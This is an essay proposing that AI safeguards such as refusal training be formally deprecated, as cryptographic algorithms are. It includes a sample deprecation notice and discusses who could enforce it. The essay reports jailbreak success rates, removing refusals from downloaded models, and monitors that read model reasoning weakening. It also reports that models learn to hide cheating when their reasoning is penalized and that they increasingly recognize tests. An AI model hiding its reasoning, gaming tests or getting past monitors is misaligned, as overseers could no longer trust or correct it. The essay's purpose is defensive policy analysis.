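AI developers come closest to retiring something on published evidence when they withdraw a benchmark. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems, in August 2024, and the industry widely used it to compare models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In one case, the test rejected any repair that didn't use a function name the problem never mentioned. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

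Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce official fixes or exact wording for some of the problems. OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases. OpenAI set no deadline for other developers to switch and had no power to enforce one.

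Benchmarks also stop being useful when models score near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, so these benchmarks could barely distinguish it from a better model.

Withdrawing a benchmark is much easier than retiring a safeguard, because nobody relies on a benchmark for protection. Continuing to quote an old benchmark score misleads readers, but switching off a monitor may let an attacker through, since a monitor that experts can beat may still stop everyone else.

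The trigger for deprecating a safeguard should depend on how much effort an attack takes. A standards body might deprecate a technique when two independent teams, each using at most 100 hours of work and $10,000 of computing, find universal jailbreaks for products that use it from at least two developers. Requiring two developers would help distinguish a weak technique from one company's bad implementation. A third party could repeat the attacks confidentially, so nobody would have to publish the prompts.

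The body would have to repeat these tests because a safeguard, unlike a fixed cipher, can get stronger when its developer retrains it. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers still found a way around every system. A 40-fold increase adds only about five bits of security, but several hours is enough to discourage a casual attacker. The figure covers all of a system's safeguards together, so it doesn't show that refusal training improved.

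Companies have also dropped safeguards without evidence that the safeguards had failed. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its safety framework, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. The next month, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, arguing that if one company paused, less careful developers would set the pace.

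These decisions may have been reasonable, but in each case the company was able to rewrite its own promise. By contrast, a company that still uses SHA-1 can't change how NIST classifies it.

### Whether there is anything to switch to

When NIST withdrew DES, AES was already available as a replacement and was better in nearly every respect. The replacement for refusal training is the same technique plus a monitor. If a deprecation notice led developers to drop refusal training, more people would succeed with undisguised harmful requests. The notice should therefore target *relying on refusal training alone*, much as NIST disallowed Triple DES only for new encryption.

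Monitors that read a model's reasoning are a harder case. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties these monitors need are weakening. The obvious substitute is to read the model's internal activity, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, concludes that such methods don't yet provide as much insight. A standards body could warn developers that reasoning monitors are getting weaker, but it couldn't sensibly set a date for removing them.

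### Finding out who uses a technique

A chatbot's answers don't reveal how its developer trained it, so it is hard to check whether a developer has stopped using a technique. One example is the industry's norm against training on a model's reasoning, which grew out of OpenAI's 2025 finding that penalizing a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its cheating. That July, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several leading companies and institutes, asked developers to consider how their choices affect monitors that read a model's reasoning.

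Developers have expressed the norm cautiously. The Frontier Model Forum's recommendation on chains of thought (CoTs), the reasoning a model writes out, is "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'". It adds that other considerations may override this and that training on the reasoning could turn out to be safer. OpenAI has a firmer policy against directly grading reasoning during reinforcement learning, but after discovering accidental violations, it described avoiding such violations as an aim. No company appears to have made a promise on this that outsiders can check.

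This norm is the closest thing in alignment to disallowing a technique, but it exists to protect another technique, the reasoning monitor. It also has no start date and no agreed list of exceptions.

Companies have had trouble telling whether they follow it themselves. OpenAI found its lapses with a new automated system. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses the technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to reward code. Anthropic had already found and reported a smaller error of the same kind in Claude Opus 4.6. Redwood estimates that a few hours would have been enough to find the larger error in the earlier models it affected, and a couple of person-weeks enough to build a fairly reliable check.

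A simple check is to inspect 100 random samples of the reward code's input. If 8% of episodes have the error, the chance that the check misses it is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have found it less than 1% of the time. In both cases, the inspector needs access to the training system.

In a workable arrangement, each developer would publish a list of the safeguards it relies on against each serious harm and let inspectors see the training behind them. A standards body could use the list to identify which developers to notify when it retires a technique. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could check the list if their agreements covered training.

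The wording of a rule also affects how easily anyone can check it. The online debate *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* is about how to limit "neuralese", reasoning that a model carries out in internal numbers instead of text. One proposal would let companies use a model internally only if it can't complete sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. A critic replies that companies would then argue about the test results after they had already paid for the model, and would be tempted to patch it instead of repeating the training. The critic would rather ban the architecture before anyone builds a model with it.

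A rule that retires a method by name seems better when someone can define the method exactly. It is closer to how NIST disallows algorithms, and a company can check its plans against it before spending money. But a developer can change the method slightly and claim the rule no longer applies. A rule that tests results avoids that problem, but it becomes less trustworthy as models get better at recognizing tests.

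### Removing models from servers and from the world

A company can retire a model very quickly once it decides to. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers after complaints (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model again on February 13. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

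The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision to retire GPT-4o a "calculated breach of trust" and complained about the short notice. Some users started building their own versions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026). This time OpenAI kept to its retirement date. It also removed the GPT-5.1 models on March 11, four months after releasing them, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. All these models stayed available to software developers, so even hosting a model on a central server doesn't guarantee that it will be completely retired.

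OpenAI retired GPT-4o because few people used it and newer models were ready, not because a safeguard had failed. Its successors may have used much the same refusal training. But the protests are relevant to replacing reward models, which shape how a model talks. The Decoder describes GPT-4o's style as people-pleasing, which safety researchers consider a defect but many users missed. A company that replaces a reward model for encouraging flattery should expect complaints from users who liked it.

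In some ways, retiring a technique should be easier in AI than in cryptography. A handful of companies run the most capable models on their own servers, where one change reaches every user. They also train new models every few months, so they can adopt a better technique in the next release. By contrast, engineers had to remove SHA-1 from millions of separate products.

Downloadable models are the main exception, because the developer can't recall them. The AI Security Institute found that on cybersecurity tasks the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A person who can't get past a company's new monitor can wait about half a year, download a model with similar hacking skills and cheaply remove its refusals. An outdated signing key built into a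 car's chip is also hard to replace, but the car's owner usually wants it fixed.

### Who could enforce a date

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in sales could owe $1.5 billion. The office can also demand technical documents, which would help it find out who uses a technique. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

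These powers apply to particular providers and models. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, but the AI Act doesn't give it a simple way to ban one technique everywhere. The Commission could instead revise the code of practice so that developers who sign it agree to stop relying on a deprecated technique. Staffing also limits enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reports that by March only eight member states had given the Commission a contact for national enforcement. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product.

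The US federal government relies on companies' promises. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026. The title of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord's legal force fairly well. In December the companies accepted deadlines, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists. Each company is to hire an outside auditor and publish a timeline for technical safety controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027.

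The accord is useful because it gives someone outside each company a reason to ask which safeguards the company relies on. But each company sets its own minimum, and the auditors have no deadline. If a public list of deprecated techniques existed, the auditors could at least check companies against it.

Government buyers can refuse a product without new legislation. After 2030, US agencies may not buy products that use SHA-1, and they could put a similar condition in contracts for AI. Contracts have already been used to influence how models behave. In July 2025 an executive order told agencies to include requirements on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality when buying language models. But agencies also want the most capable model available, so they may waive a safeguard when it limits what they can do with the model.

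Cloud companies come closest to having the kind of power Chrome has. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host models from many developers, including open-weight ones, and can place a monitor in front of any of them. By 2025 Microsoft required customers to get approval before switching off its standard filters for OpenAI's models, and Amazon set end-of-life dates for the models it hosted. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they would sometimes have to enforce a deadline against a company they had invested in. They also can't enforce one on customers who run models on their own hardware.

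Insurers can refuse to cover a practice, though they can't forbid it. In the early 2020s many cyber insurers made coverage depend on multifactor authentication, which pushed companies to adopt it. Some insurers have preferred to avoid the risk from AI. From January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, offered them exclusions for harm from generative AI. Until insurers have more claims to learn from, they will struggle to estimate how much a better monitor should reduce a premium.

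Cloud companies look like the best place to start because they could quickly apply one rule to many developers. The Commission could use its legal powers against large developers that run their own servers.

### A sample deprecation notice

Refusal training is a good first candidate because the evidence against relying on it alone is strong and a better arrangement exists. Suppose the main cloud companies agreed to follow an independent standards body, and in January 2027 that body issued this invented notice:

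- **Status.** Relying on refusal training alone against high-severity misuse is deprecated from March 1, 2027. It is disallowed for newly released models from September 1, 2027, and for all hosted models from March 1, 2028. Refusal training combined with other safeguards remains acceptable.
- **Scope.** The notice covers any hosted model that, without its safeguards, could give a non-expert substantial help with a chemical or biological weapon, or could break into a defended company network unaided. A developer relies on refusal training "alone" if no separate monitor can block a conversation. Ordinary content rules, such as those on profanity, are outside the scope.
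- **Evidence.** Adaptive attacks defeat defenses trained into a model nearly every time. AISI's testers have found a way around every system they tried. In a 2025 test by Anthropic with 10,000 computer-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against a Claude model alone and 4.4% when monitors protected it.
- **Permitted interim use.** Until the relevant date, a developer may rely on refusal training alone if it verifies the identity of users who work on the listed subjects, has a separate model review each day's conversations within 24 hours, and closes accounts that misuse the service.
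- **Replacement.** The developer must add a monitor that can block conversations. Attackers whom the developer didn't choose must spend 1,000 hours on the combined system, with full knowledge of its design, without finding a universal jailbreak. The system may wrongly refuse at most one in 1,000 harmless requests, and must block conversations on the listed subjects if the monitor fails. The developer must repeat the test for each new base model.
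- **Released weights.** Models that people have already downloaded get the label "legacy". Cloud companies must put an approved monitor in front of any covered open-weight model from September 1, 2027.
- **Expiry.** The notice lapses on March 1, 2029, unless the body renews it on new evidence.

The dates are short by cryptographic standards, since Triple DES got about six years. But GPT-5.1 lasted only four months in ChatGPT, so a year would be longer than some models stay in use. Anthropic and OpenAI already run separate monitors for biological misuse, and Constitutional Classifiers++ adds only about 1% to the computation. For companies like these, the main new burden would be the independent test.

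Passing that test may make the replacement seem more secure than it is. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without one gives 95% confidence that the average is no more than three per 1,000 hours, so each could take as little as about 330 hours. At $100 an hour, that is roughly $33,000, less than the SHA-1 forgery of 2020 cost. A monitor that passed would be much better than refusal training alone, but a criminal group could still afford to defeat it. The notice should therefore expire, and the body should publish the number of hours alongside the word "acceptable".

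In the example, a developer that runs a covered model on its own servers and sells outside the EU could still ignore the notice, and so could anyone running downloaded weights at home.

### Objections to standardizing so early

A company might add an approved monitor, advertise that it complies and stop looking for other weaknesses. This risk of false assurance is serious. Validated cryptography did not protect websites from Heartbleed, for example. A deprecation notice is safer than a certificate in one respect, because buyers learn from it only that a practice is inadequate. But any notice that names a replacement will make that replacement look approved. Publishing how much effort went into the test would help careful buyers, though many people will check only whether a technique is approved or deprecated.

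Other critics would worry that standards could lock a young field into its current methods. If a standard had required monitors that read reasoning in 2025, developers might now be keeping them just to comply, even as they became less useful. A ban on training on reasoning could be worse, because it might keep researchers from learning whether some forms of that training make models safer. This is a strong argument against requiring one alignment method, but a weaker one against retiring a practice that has already failed, since developers remain free to replace it with something new. Research should be exempt, and any system that passes the test should qualify as a replacement, even if it has no monitor that reads reasoning.

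A notice could also do harm by discouraging developers from using a weak safeguard before they have installed a better one. The retirement of SHA-1 raised the same worry about people with old phones, but the problem is easier to solve here. Keeping refusal training takes almost no effort, so the notice can require developers to keep it while they add the monitor.

Large companies could afford to comply with the rules more easily than their smaller rivals, and might write them to suit products they already sell. A thousand hours of test attacks at $100 an hour costs $100,000, which is trivial for OpenAI but a real expense for a new company. The rules wouldn't apply to most small companies, since they don't run models capable of serious harm. Those that do could rent an approved monitor from a cloud company, much as small software firms use a validated cryptographic library instead of paying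 to validate their own, although the test would still have to cover their base model.

Retiring a technique would also require deciding who writes the rules. Six companies signed the White House accord, and their employees and advisers have much of the knowledge about these safeguards. A standards body would need their evidence but shouldn't let them choose the pass mark. NIST's practice of publishing drafts and answering comments is a reasonable protection, but Dual EC also got through a standards process. An independent budget for attacks would be a better protection, because a small company that suspected a rival's approved monitor was weak could ask the body to pay someone to break it.
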